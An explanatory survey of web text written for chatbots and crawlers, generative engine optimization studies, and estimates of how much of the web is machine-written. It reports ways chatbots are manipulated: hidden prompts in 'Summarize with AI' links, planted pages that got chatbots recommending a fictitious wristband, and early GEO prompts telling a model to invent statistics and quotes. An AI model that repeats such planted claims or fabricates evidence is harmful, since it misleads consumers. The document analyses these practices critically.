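# Web text written mainly for machine readers and its effect on future training data

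## What does it mean to write for machine readers?

Text for machine readers is text that someone publishes mainly for programs to process. These programs include crawlers, search systems and language models like those behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and then generate their own. People may read the page too, but the publisher would lose little if nobody did. For example, a software company might publish a ranking of the best accounting packages, with its own product at the top, in the hope that a chatbot will use it. A person or a language model can write such text, and language models can also write pages meant for people.

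Programs now make up a large part of the web's audience. A later revision of *From Crawled to Published* (2025) puts bots at 60.8% of Internet traffic as of August 2026. Much of the growth in bot traffic comes from chatbots that look things up while a user waits. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that page fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold over 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites. Much of what these programs read is ordinary prose written for people, but some publishers have started to write for the programs.

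### The programs that read

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically for a search index, an archive or a training corpus. Site owners can use a public file, robots.txt, to say what crawlers may read, but a crawler's operator can choose to ignore it. A retriever is the part of a search or chatbot system that selects pages for a language model to read before it answers. A generative search engine combines a retriever with a language model to answer questions in prose based on the retrieved pages, usually with citations. Examples include Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews, and ChatGPT when it searches the web.

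A pretraining corpus is the filtered collection of text on which developers first train a language model. The public web is its largest source, and much of that text comes through Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), the crawl's main engineer describes the share of the web it covers as "very, very small". Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* cites a Mozilla audit in which 64% of the language models released between 2019 and 2023 had trained on Common Crawl data in some form.

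### One page, two routes

Suppose a small firm that makes bicycle trailers for dogs publishes a page titled "The best dog trailers for bicycles" and puts its own trailer first.

On Thursday somebody asks a chatbot which trailer to buy for a heavy dog. The system turns the question into one or more searches, and the retriever picks a handful of pages, including the firm's. A fetcher downloads the firm's page and converts it into a form the model can read. The model reads it alongside the others and writes a recommendation. This first route takes days at most. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried it with a page on his little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had invented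 the contest, so no accurate page competed with his. New pages also do well on ordinary time-sensitive questions. Among dated pages that Chinese-language engines cited for such questions, 61% were under 30 days old, compared with 32% across all questions, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026).

The chatbot's copy of the page differs from what a visitor sees. Chen and colleagues planted unguessable codes in test pages on servers they controlled, then asked chatbots to report the codes. No service read content that appears only after a browser runs JavaScript, and xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another. After a page changed, their answers could still draw on the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. If the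 trailer firm wants a chatbot to read its claims, it should put them in plain text near the top of the page.

The page may also reach a model by the second route, as training data. Common Crawl's program, CCBot, collected pages for the August crawl between the 7th and the 20th, and Common Crawl released them on the 24th, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of the 2.14 billion pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so a page only a few days old could have been included, though the number of pages CCBot takes from a domain depends partly on how well other sites link to it. Next, a team assembling a training corpus downloads the archive, extracts the text and applies quality filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which pages to keep. A developer trains a model on what remains, which takes weeks or months, then tests and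 releases it. By then the trailer page could be a year old, or even several years old, because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls and later developers can use them.

On the second route, the model answers without consulting the page. The page's text, along with billions of others, has slightly changed what the model tends to write about dog trailers, and the model may name the firm without running a search or giving a link. Some systems rely heavily on such stored knowledge. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a setup labelled GPT-Tool ran no searches on simple factual questions and still got every one right, while GPT-Search searched on 98% of them. On trending topics, where stored knowledge goes out of date, GPT-Tool covered 51% of the relevant concepts and GPT-Search 72%.

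The firm does not have to choose between search and training. OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each, and site owners can block either one. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company may use the results of a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers.

### Why most writers have the first route in mind

Nobody seems to have surveyed publishers about this, but their incentives strongly favour writing to be cited in AI answers over writing to be included in training data. The trailer firm can ask a chatbot about dog trailers next week, see whether its page turns up, change the wording and ask again. It gets no such feedback from training. Every corpus filters the crawl, and Search Engine Journal notes that the leading laboratories stopped disclosing their data mixes around 2023. If a model released in 2028 mentions the trailer, the firm won't be able to tell which page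 was responsible. Marketers also emphasise citation. Brandkit's *Common Crawl, AI Visibility, and Your Place Brand*, a vendor's guide, calls citation in AI answers "the active battleground" and describes it as largely decoupled from inclusion in training.

The separation between writing for AI search and writing for training data is overstated. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) followed 90 days of answers in two markets and replayed the engines' searches. ChatGPT cited only pages its searches had returned, which supports the separation. But the model's stored knowledge influenced what it searched for, which retrieved pages it used, and which brands the answer named, sometimes with no supporting page. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, also collects pages written for this month's answers, so they can affect how a later model searches even if their authors never thought about training data.

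People wrote web pages for programs before chatbots existed. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing pages so that they rank higher in search results. Search spam is the disreputable form of SEO, such as hiding keywords in text the colour of the background or linking a ring of sites to one another so that they look important. Content farms, which came out of the same trade, are sites or groups of sites that publish large numbers of cheap pages to earn money from traffic, links or placement. Language models have since made it very cheap to stock them with synthetic filler, machine-written pages that add volume but little or no new information. Practitioners of generative engine optimization (GEO) similarly change pages so that generative search engines use, cite or recommend them. Search spam still had to bring a person to the page, where they could doubt what they saw.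 In a Pew Research Center study cited by Chen and colleagues, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time, so a page can now serve its purpose without persuading any visitor. Search specialists also told Germain that chatbots are vulnerable to tricks that search engines had become able to resist.

### An open appeal to write for training

Publishers rarely say they want their pages in training data, but Common Crawl's own blog has urged them to seek a place there. In *From SEO to AIO*, Stephen Burns (2025), who leads web intelligence at Common Crawl, argued that businesses must be in AI training datasets if customers are to keep finding them. He advised site owners to check that no default setting was blocking crawlers, to publish in English as well as the local language, and to spread their content over several domains so that some of it would survive processing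 into a corpus. Most of this advice only opens existing pages to crawlers, but a company that follows the last suggestion publishes extra copies for them.

Burns accepts that a page can appear in live results without having been in the training data. But he argues that a model will not include a brand in its searches if the brand was absent from its training data, which makes retrieval much less likely. *What Drives AI Citations?* gives that mechanism some support, but the evidence in Burns's post gives it much less. Customers told Burns that ChatGPT had sent them to his garage, but he had also worked hard to make the garage rank well in local search, and live retrieval would explain the visits just as well. He also says that a Los Angeles children's hospital is missing from chatbot answers because a Cloudflare default blocks AI crawlers. A block that broad could keep the hospital out of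 both training data and live results, so the example doesn't show which one matters. Common Crawl also has an interest in the argument, because its archive is worth more when fewer sites refuse CCBot.

One copy of the post carries a note marking it as obsolete, probably because of a fault in the site's template rather than a retraction. The same note appeared on Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) and on its report of an unrelated event, *IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (2024), but other copies of the post and the workshop report lack it. Burns had not changed his mind by 2026, when *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presented a free guide for marketers with the line "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That claim is too strong, since OpenAI and others run their own crawlers, and Burns had observed in 2025 that models pick up facts about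 absent companies from reviews and forums.

### Written by machines, written for machines

Intent is easiest to see when the publisher declares it. In September 2024, Jeremy Howard proposed that websites offer a file named llms.txt, a short map of the site for language models to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them. Templates account for 68%, most of them from site-building software such as Wix. About 1.4% show signs of having been copied from a chatbot, and 287 files still contain the citation markers that ChatGPT leaves when somebody copies its answer. At least one looks like a person's joke, telling the model to believe it is a dog and bark. Files with the same declared reader therefore came from ordinary software, language models and people. A study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, which Common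 Crawl cites, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on the domains it covered had never been requested.

We can sort web text into four groups by whether a person or a language model wrote it and whether it is meant for people or machines. Text from plugin templates fits none of these groups, because "machine-written" here means written by a language model.

| | For people | For machines |
|---|---|---|
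| Written by a person | A nurse's diary of night shifts | Germain's hot-dog ranking; the llms.txt file that tells a model to bark |
| Written by a machine | A dog walker's home page, drafted with a chatbot for local customers | An llms.txt file pasted from ChatGPT; synthetic filler meant to catch a search engine |

Detectors of machine-written text can at best tell whether a language model wrote a page, not whether the page was meant for people or machines. They look for patterns common in language models' prose, such as unusually predictable wording, and they sometimes misjudge authorship. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) correct for these errors and estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. That figure includes pages meant for people as well as pages meant for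 machines. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) aims to detect sites made up mostly of machine-written text. It notes that some of them seem to farm advertising revenue, but leaves who makes them, and why, to future work.

We can only infer who the columns were written for, using incentives, links, scale and readership. Incentives are probably the best guide. A software company gains when a chatbot repeats its ranking, even if nobody visits the page, whereas a newspaper that depends on subscriptions loses when a chatbot repeats its articles and nobody visits. Links are weaker evidence. People are unlikely to come across a page that no other site links to, but the poorly linked tiers in the sample of Visokay and colleagues include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, who presumably want customers. Thousands of pages from a staff of two suggest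 that nobody expects people to read them all, though a shop's catalogue can be hard to distinguish from such a site.

In practice, readership rarely shows whether a page was written mainly for machines. Only the site's owner and its hosts can see the logs, and because bots make up most of the Internet's traffic, a majority of machine visits is weak evidence of what the owner intended. Some bots also look like human readers in the logs. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary web browser and sends a median of six requests per question, mostly from addresses outside data centres. A publisher counting visits by browser name would therefore count one question to xAI's chatbot as about six human readers.

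## How does generative engine optimization work, and how well?

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named generative engine optimization and ran the first large test of it. They posted the paper in November 2023 and published a revised version at a data-mining conference the following August. They worried that website owners would lose visitors once search engines answered questions directly, and wanted to give owners some influence over how much of each answer drew on their pages.

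The researchers first needed a way to measure a page's influence on an answer. Search results list pages by rank, but an answer in prose has no ranking. One page may support the first sentence and another the next two, and a single sentence may cite both.

### Measuring a page's share of an answer

Aggarwal and colleagues count words. Their simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that appear in sentences citing the page:

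word share = words in sentences citing the source ÷ words in the whole answer

If a sentence cites several sources, they divide its words equally among them. A second measure gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read:

position-adjusted word share = sum of (words × e^(−p/n)) over sentences citing the source ÷ words in the whole answer

Here p is the position of the sentence, n is the number of sentences in the answer, and e is about 2.718. The researchers then rescale the sources' scores so that they add up to 100% for each answer.

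Suppose a chatbot recommends a dog trailer in four sentences and cites two pages, one from the trailer firm and one from an independent reviewer.

| Sentence | Words | Page cited | Weight, e^(−p/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Firm | 0.78 |
| 2 | 10 | Reviewer | 0.61 |
| 3 | 20 | Reviewer | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10 | Both | 0.37 |

The firm gets the 20 words of the first sentence and half of the last, for 25 of the 60 words, or 42%. The reviewer gets the other 35, or 58%. With the weights, the firm has 20 × 0.78 + 5 × 0.37, or about 17.4, and the reviewer has 10 × 0.61 + 20 × 0.47 + 5 × 0.37, also about 17.4. Dividing both by 60 and rescaling gives each page 50%, so being cited first fully offsets the firm's lower word count.

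Neither measure depends on what the answer says about the trailer. The firm would score just as well if the first sentence warned that the trailer tips over on corners. Aggarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate each citation on seven subjective qualities, such as its relevance and how likely a user is to click on it.

### The first tests

For each of 1,000 test questions, the researchers took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again. The questions come from GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 that mixes real Google and Bing searches with debate topics, essay questions from an Oxford college and questions written by GPT-4.

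"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine ways of rewriting a page. Three add statistics, quotations or references to credible sources. Another repeats keywords from the question, an old search-engine trick. The other five change the style, making the page more authoritative, more fluent, easier to understand, more technical or richer in unusual words.

Unedited pages had an average position-adjusted share of 19.3%, close to the 20% each of five equal sources would get. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding references to 24.6%. The paper's well-known claim of a gain of "up to 40%" is the relative increase from 19.3% to 27.2%, or about eight percentage points. An authoritative tone raised the share to 21.3%, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

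The researchers repeated the test on Perplexity with 200 questions. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%. Perplexity does not let users choose which web pages it retrieves, so the researchers uploaded the pages as files. Both tests therefore measure the effect of a rewrite only after the model has been given the page, and don't show whether a rewrite makes the page more likely to be retrieved.

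### Learning the rules from the engine

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their strategies by hand. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, which derives strategies from an engine's answers. AutoGEO has the engine answer thousands of questions, each from five pages. For each question, it takes the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most and asks a language model to explain the difference. Further prompts condense the explanations into short observations, merge these in batches into candidate rules, and discard rules that are vague or spurious. One surviving rule is to cover all the key aspects of a topic.

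A large model then rewrites pages with the rules in its prompt. Wu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do this at less than 1% of the cost. They first trained it to imitate the large model's rewrites, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that increased the page's share, followed the rules and kept the original meaning.

They tested both versions on GEO-bench, on research questions that call for long answers, and on shopping questions from real chatbot conversations. The table shows the rewritten page's position-adjusted share of answers written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Fluency was the best of the nine older strategies on all three sets.

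| Questions | Unedited | Fluency | AutoGEO, large model | AutoGEO, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEO-bench | 19.4% | 23.7% | 34.9% | 27.1% |
| Research | 20.2% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Shopping | 18.3% | 23.0% | 34.1% | 25.3% |

Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 36%, which matches their figures if it is the average gain of both AutoGEO versions over the fluency strategy. Compared with unedited pages, the large model's gains on Gemini range from 80% to 117%. Gains on other engines were smaller. When Claude 3 Haiku answered the GEO-bench questions, the large model raised a page's share only from 19.3% to 22.3%.

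The rules depend more on the kind of question than on the engine. Wu and colleagues found that, for research questions, the rules for any two of Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by about 80%. On Gemini, the rules for shopping questions overlapped with those for the other two sets of questions by only 35% to 40%, partly because the shopping rules emphasized step-by-step instructions more. A trailer firm would therefore do better to study shopping questions than to write a separate page for each chatbot.

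The researchers call AutoGEO cooperative because the engine's answers stayed about as clear and as faithful to their sources as before. That was broadly true on Gemini, but on Claude one of the two faithfulness scores for the research questions fell from 97% to 85%.

### Designing a page from scratch

*Think Before Writing* (Liu and Xu, 2026) presents FeatGEO, which writes a new page rather than editing an existing one as AutoGEO does. FeatGEO describes a page with 13 numbers, which measure features such as heading depth, the density of statistics and quotations, and fluency. It first generates a range of questions on a topic, identifies the pages that the engine cites repeatedly, and estimates the 13 numbers for those pages.

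FeatGEO then runs an evolutionary search. A language model turns each set of numbers into writing instructions and writes a page to match. FeatGEO puts the page alongside five pages from Google, has the engine answer questions using all six, and scores the new page for visibility and quality. It discards the sets of numbers that do worse on both and makes small random changes to the rest to produce the next round, for eight rounds in all.

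Liu and Xu's test pages were advertisements. FeatGEO raised the advertisement's share from 13.3% to 18.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, from 8.9% to 15.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.2% to 10.2% with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. An equal share among six sources would be 16.7%, so the optimized advertisement still had less than an equal share with Gemini and Qwen-Plus.

All nine older strategies and AutoGEO made these advertisements less visible than the unedited versions. Most of them helped on pages written by people, where the average share rose from 18.7% to 19.7%, and AutoGEO reached 22.9%. Liu and Xu think that a model's prose is already so fluent that further rewriting only adds redundancy. If they are right, rewriting will help publishers less as more of them draft their pages with chatbots.

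FeatGEO also had more attempts than the older methods in this comparison, which may explain some of its lead. For each topic, it tried dozens of pages, using about 366 model calls and half an hour, and Liu and Xu reported the most visible one. The older methods rewrote the page without any such search. A fairer test would let them keep the best of several dozen rewrites too.

### Why the gains are often small

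Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) judged the early strategies much less favourably in *C-SEO Bench*. They tested them on about 1,900 questions in six areas: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They also added two methods of their own. One combines several older strategies, and the other puts a summary styled like an llms.txt file at the top of the page. They measured how much earlier the answer cited the page after the rewrite, rather than counting words.

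Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject showed a statistically significant improvement. All three involved the researchers' own methods on products or games, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. No method produced a significant improvement with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The summary worked best for retail products, moving a page up by 0.36 places on average. Placing the unedited page first among the documents given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. Adding statistics to pages about debate topics moved them down by 0.8 places.

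Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with *GEO* to the different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. That is probably part of the reason, but the early strategies have also done worse on the original measure. When Wu and colleagues tried them on GEO-bench with Gemini, adding statistics raised a page's share from 19.4% to 19.9%, compared with a rise from 19.3% to 25.2% in the first tests. Adding quotations raised it to 23.1%, compared with 27.2% in the first tests. Wu and colleagues drew their pages from a different collection, so the newer model may not account for all of the change. Even so, firms that follow the 2023 advice can't count on gains as large as those first reported.

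Gains also shrink when competitors use the same methods. Puerto and colleagues tested questions about products or games with up to ten competing pages each, and increased the number of pages that used a given method. The average benefit fell steadily and approached zero when every page used the method. The shares of an answer add up to 100%, so a page can only gain what other pages lose. In the main *GEO* test, the researchers rewrote one page in five. When adding quotations raised that page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, the combined share of the other four fell from about 81% to 73%.

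Aggarwal and colleagues also tried rewriting all five pages at once. Adding references cut the visibility of Google's top result by 30% and raised that of the fifth result by 115%, which they took as a sign that the technique could help small websites compete. It may, but the percentages exaggerate the benefit because each is relative to the page's own starting share. A page that started with very little can double its share by taking a few words from a page that had many. This is why the five changes average about +25% even though the total cannot have grown.

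*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) suggests that this competition may not benefit readers, though it could if firms competed by adding useful facts. Its simulation used AutoGEO, which Xiong had also worked on, to rewrite pages for shopping questions over five rounds. The engine's prompt warned the model about such manipulation. After the early rounds, page quality fell below that of the originals, and the answers became less useful than they would have been without any rewriting.

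Penalizing pages that look optimized can also hurt good pages, because figures and references are common in both. Xu and colleagues study this problem in a simplified mathematical model, in which an engine chooses how heavily to penalize signs of manipulation. The more strongly those signs correlate with quality, the more a penalty hurts good pages. Above a certain correlation, the engine does best with no penalty.

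### What companies do differently

Companies that sell generative engine optimization can't assume that an engine will retrieve a page, so they try to get it retrieved. Most of these experiments leave retrieval out. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by researchers at Indiana University, compared five academic studies with the methods of four companies: Profound, Goodie, AirOps and AthenaHQ. The academic studies all assume that the engine has already retrieved the page, and they modify only the content owner's site. Four of the five ran entirely offline.

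For our trailer firm, such a company would have a language model list the many ways people might ask about dog trailers and write a text to match each one. It would then publish these texts on the firm's own site and on others that chatbots often cite, such as Reddit. Afterwards it would keep asking live chatbots the questions, record which pages they cited, and adjust the campaign.

Wen and colleagues argue that academic tests can miss large commercial effects because an engine passes only a limited number of pages to the model. A slight improvement in retrieval can therefore lift a page over the cut-off and take it from no visibility to a prominent mention. This argument is plausible and fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that a page's place in the model's input matters more than its style. But Wen and colleagues relied on the companies' own websites and technical blogs, which show what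 the companies sell but are weaker evidence of the results their customers get.

Customers may also find it hard to tell whether a campaign worked. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions, each in an original and a reworded version. Rewording a question always changed the set of websites that the Gemini models cited. A firm that checks a campaign by asking a chatbot two or three questions could easily mistake this variation for success or failure.

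Wen and colleagues also worry that a promotional forum post can enter a chatbot's answer as ordinary evidence, without the label that a search advertisement carries. They want chatbots to mark answers that rely on sources with clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags. They accept that broader labelling would also catch honest pages, but their narrower version would miss covert posts that lack these signals.

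### The wristband that did not exist

Wen and colleagues cite two recent incidents as signs of emerging risk. In one, Microsoft reported that "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts meant to make assistants recommend particular companies. In the other, marketing firms caused chatbots to recommend fictitious or low-quality products, according to an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026).

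The entry's summary is AI-generated and names no product. It probably refers to an investigation that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired on 15 March 2026 in a program for World Consumer Rights Day, although the entry is dated the day before. The investigation included a staged demonstration with a fictitious smart wristband called Apollo-9. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working at CCTV's request bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an ordinary shopping site, then used it to invent the wristband and publish AI-written reviews attributed to nonexistent customers and experts. China Daily says CCTV's own reporters invented the product and that more than a dozen promotional articles were published.

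Two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband within hours, China Daily reports. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it, according to China Media Project. One chatbot repeated that the product had "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). Both are meaningless marketing phrases, put online in the hope that chatbots would repeat them.

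A chatbot that repeats an article within hours has almost certainly found it through live search, although the OECD entry describes the technique as poisoning training data. The result is more worrying in one respect than Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, which had no competition, because Apollo-9 appeared in answers to general questions about smart wristbands, when there were plenty of real products to recommend. The reports don't make clear how many times the demonstrators had to ask, or how many chatbots ignored the articles.

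The demonstration also provides no evidence about the low-quality products in the OECD entry. The closest evidence on those is China Daily's statement that the investigation found companies publishing promotional articles in bulk to influence chatbots.

### Are the additions true?

Optimizing a page in these ways tends to add figures, quotations and references. Liu and Xu found that statistics and references contributed most to FeatGEO's visibility. Readers usually take such details as signs that the writer has done some research, but in the original experiments a language model was allowed to make them up.

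The first version of *GEO* (2023) printed the instructions that GPT-3.5 received for editing web pages. The instructions for adding statistics included the sentence "Addition of fake data is expected". Those for references allowed the model to invent sources as long as they sounded plausible and did not mislead the reader, and those for quotations called for more of them "even though fake and artificial". In one of the paper's examples of success, a page about robots gained the claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", which raised the page's visibility by 66%. In another, a page about Swiss chocolate gained a mention of a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", which raised its visibility by 132%. Given the instructions, GPT-3.5 may well have invented both the 70% figure and the research group.

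Some later researchers have tightened the instructions. The prompts in *AgenticGEO* (2026) forbid the model to fabricate sources or quotations. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which takes competing pages into account, also rules out invented sources and unverifiable numbers, but it leaves for future work optimization under a strict test of faithfulness. Such prompts make fabrication less likely, though a model can still produce a false figure without being asked for one.

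FeatGEO's prompt for advertisements requires the brand name in every paragraph, "impressive statistics" and "authentic-sounding quotes". One of the resulting pages follows a lesson on the French Revolution with an advertisement for HistoryQuest Academy, where 90% of participants supposedly feel more empowered to discuss history. The academy is probably fictional, because the prompt has a language model suggest a realistic brand name. The page's share of the answer was 23.7%. A language model judge gave it 87.8% for quality, on a scale that includes credibility.

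The main tests of *GEO*, AutoGEO and FeatGEO did not compare the added claims with outside evidence, though AutoGEO did reward its small model for staying consistent with the original page. *GEO-Flag* (2026) presents a detector for optimized pages and applies it to Google and Gemini search results for 1,000 real queries. The detector is designed to distinguish signs of optimization from signs of machine authorship, which brings it closer than most detectors to measuring whom a page was written for. But both true and false statistics can be signs of optimization, so this kind of detector can't show which statistics are true.

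Xu and colleagues come closest to checking facts. In their simulation, unsupported claims built up on the pages round after round. They propose that engines credit each fact in a rewritten page that a language model can also find in the original, and give no credit for additions such as "expert-recommended". On their three sets of questions, this protected both the answers and the publishers' visibility better than the other defences they tried. But the scheme checks a rewrite only against the original page. If the trailer firm had already claimed a safety rating that the trailer never received, a rewrite that made the rating more prominent would earn credit for it.

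## How much of the web is now written by machines?

AutoGEO and FeatGEO use a language model to write the optimized page, and many publishers unfamiliar with either also use language models to write their pages. Early guesses about how much of the web would be machine-written were high. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The main measurements so far range from 7% to 50%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

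Visokay and colleagues got their 24% from a sample of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl archives, the latest from August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), also samples Common Crawl, but only English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), covers pages that the Internet Archive, a digital library, had saved for the first time. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. *DeGenTWeb*, by He and Govindan (2026), classifies whole sites.

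| Study | What it counts | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 24% in August 2026; 33% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Crawled English pages | Open Pangram | 10% in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's launch |
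| Dolezal and colleagues | One newly archived English page per host, with a paragraph of at least 100 words | Pangram v3 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | Dated English articles of at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% of articles published in early 2026 |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Binoculars | 7.3% of the whole sample; 20.9% of sites that first appear in early 2026 |

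The company Pangram trains its detectors on labelled examples of human and machine text. It sells the strongest versions and gives away a smaller one, open Pangram. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures how surprising a text is to one language model, divides this by how surprising a closely related model's predictions are, and treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing. Four of the five studies depend wholly or partly on Pangram's products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different detector.

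The studies also define machine-written text differently. Visokay, Bestvater and Dolezal and their colleagues all count pages that a language model only edited. Graphite mostly requires that more than half of an article look machine-written, and He and Govindan try to exclude text that a person wrote and a model polished. Detectors are not good at telling these cases apart. Visokay and colleagues tested several on 353 essays and scientific texts for which other researchers had recorded how much a language model contributed. The Pangram detectors flagged as machine-written at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words. Binoculars, another detector, flagged fewer than half of the texts in which the model had written more than three-quarters of the words.

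### New pages and old pages

Any crawl includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so the share of machine-written text is much higher among new pages than among all pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing or editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026, but on 35% of those published after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages from a single crawl, and news sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do.

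Pew Research Center notes that its 35% figure matches the one from Dolezal and colleagues. The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure covers everything published over more than three and a half years, including 2023, when machine-written pages were rarer, while the other covers pages that were new in the first half of 2025. Dolezal and colleagues call these "newly published websites", but they counted one newly archived page per host, and the host may be many years old. They judged each page only by its longest paragraph.

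Graphite grouped articles by quarter of publication and found that the machine-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. It then stayed level, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Graphite suspects the share stopped growing because publishers found that such articles did badly in search. Its sample includes only pages with article markup, which is code that identifies the type of page to search engines. Publishers who add this code probably care more than most about search traffic, so the share among all new articles could well be lower.

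If half of all new pages were machine-written, and that share stayed level, growth in the machine-written share of the whole web should be slowing down. Suppose a fifth of the web's pages are replaced each year. When 10% of all pages are machine-written, that share would rise by eight points in a year, which is a fifth of the 40-point gap between 10% and 50%. At 30%, it would rise by only four points.

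Visokay and colleagues found instead that growth in the overall share sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. Pew's simpler figures also show growth speeding up. On .com domains, the share rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. The most likely explanation is that articles levelled off while other kinds of page, such as product descriptions and company home pages, did not. Site owners may also be using language models to revise old pages, which would raise the overall share without adding new articles.

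### Counting whole sites

He and Govindan call a site machine-written only if language models produced most of its informational prose with little human input. Their program, DeGenTWeb, gathers pages from a site and extracts the main text. It discards pages that are short, contain little continuous prose or mostly repeat other pages on the site. If at least 15 pages remain, it runs Binoculars on each one. A simple classifier then labels the site using nine percentiles of the scores (the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th).

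The program needs several pages from each site because Binoculars is often wrong about a single page. To test the program, He and Govindan collected 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and made machine-written copies of 1,172 of them, using eight models to write new main text for each page. With one page per site, the program missed up to 15% of the machine-written sites in nine trials out of ten. With 15 pages, it missed at most 1.5% and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human-written sites. One site it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, whose wording is predictable to any language model trained on it.

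DeGenTWeb labelled 8,526 of 117,069 sites as machine-written, or 7.3%. That sample goes back to 2020, so it includes many sites older than ChatGPT. Among the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page was archived between January and July 2026, the share was 20.9%. The abstract describes this group too broadly, as the sites "archived by Common Crawl between January and July 2026". Because He and Govindan could not find out when each site began, they used the archive date of its earliest sampled page instead. An old site would therefore count as new if all its sampled pages were archived recently.

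The researchers could classify only 9% of the about 1.3 million sites they started with, because the rest did not have 15 suitable pages. A dog walker's five-page site, for example, would be left out whether a person or a machine wrote it.

A count of machine-written sites can also miss those whose owners take up machine writing gradually. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with at least four pages dated before ChatGPT's launch and four dated after. Binoculars scored the later pages as clearly more machine-like on 14% of the sites. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. Many of the sites in the 14% still contain too much human writing for DeGenTWeb to label them machine-written.

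### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Even an accurate detector's flags can often be wrong when few sites are machine-written. He and Govindan imagine a web where 5% of sites are machine-written, and a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1% of human-written sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it would flag all 50 machine-written ones and about 10 of the 950 human-written ones, so about one flag in six would be wrong.

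Researchers can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong, as long as they know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it catches, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are the machine-written ones that it caught plus the human-written ones that it flagged by mistake:

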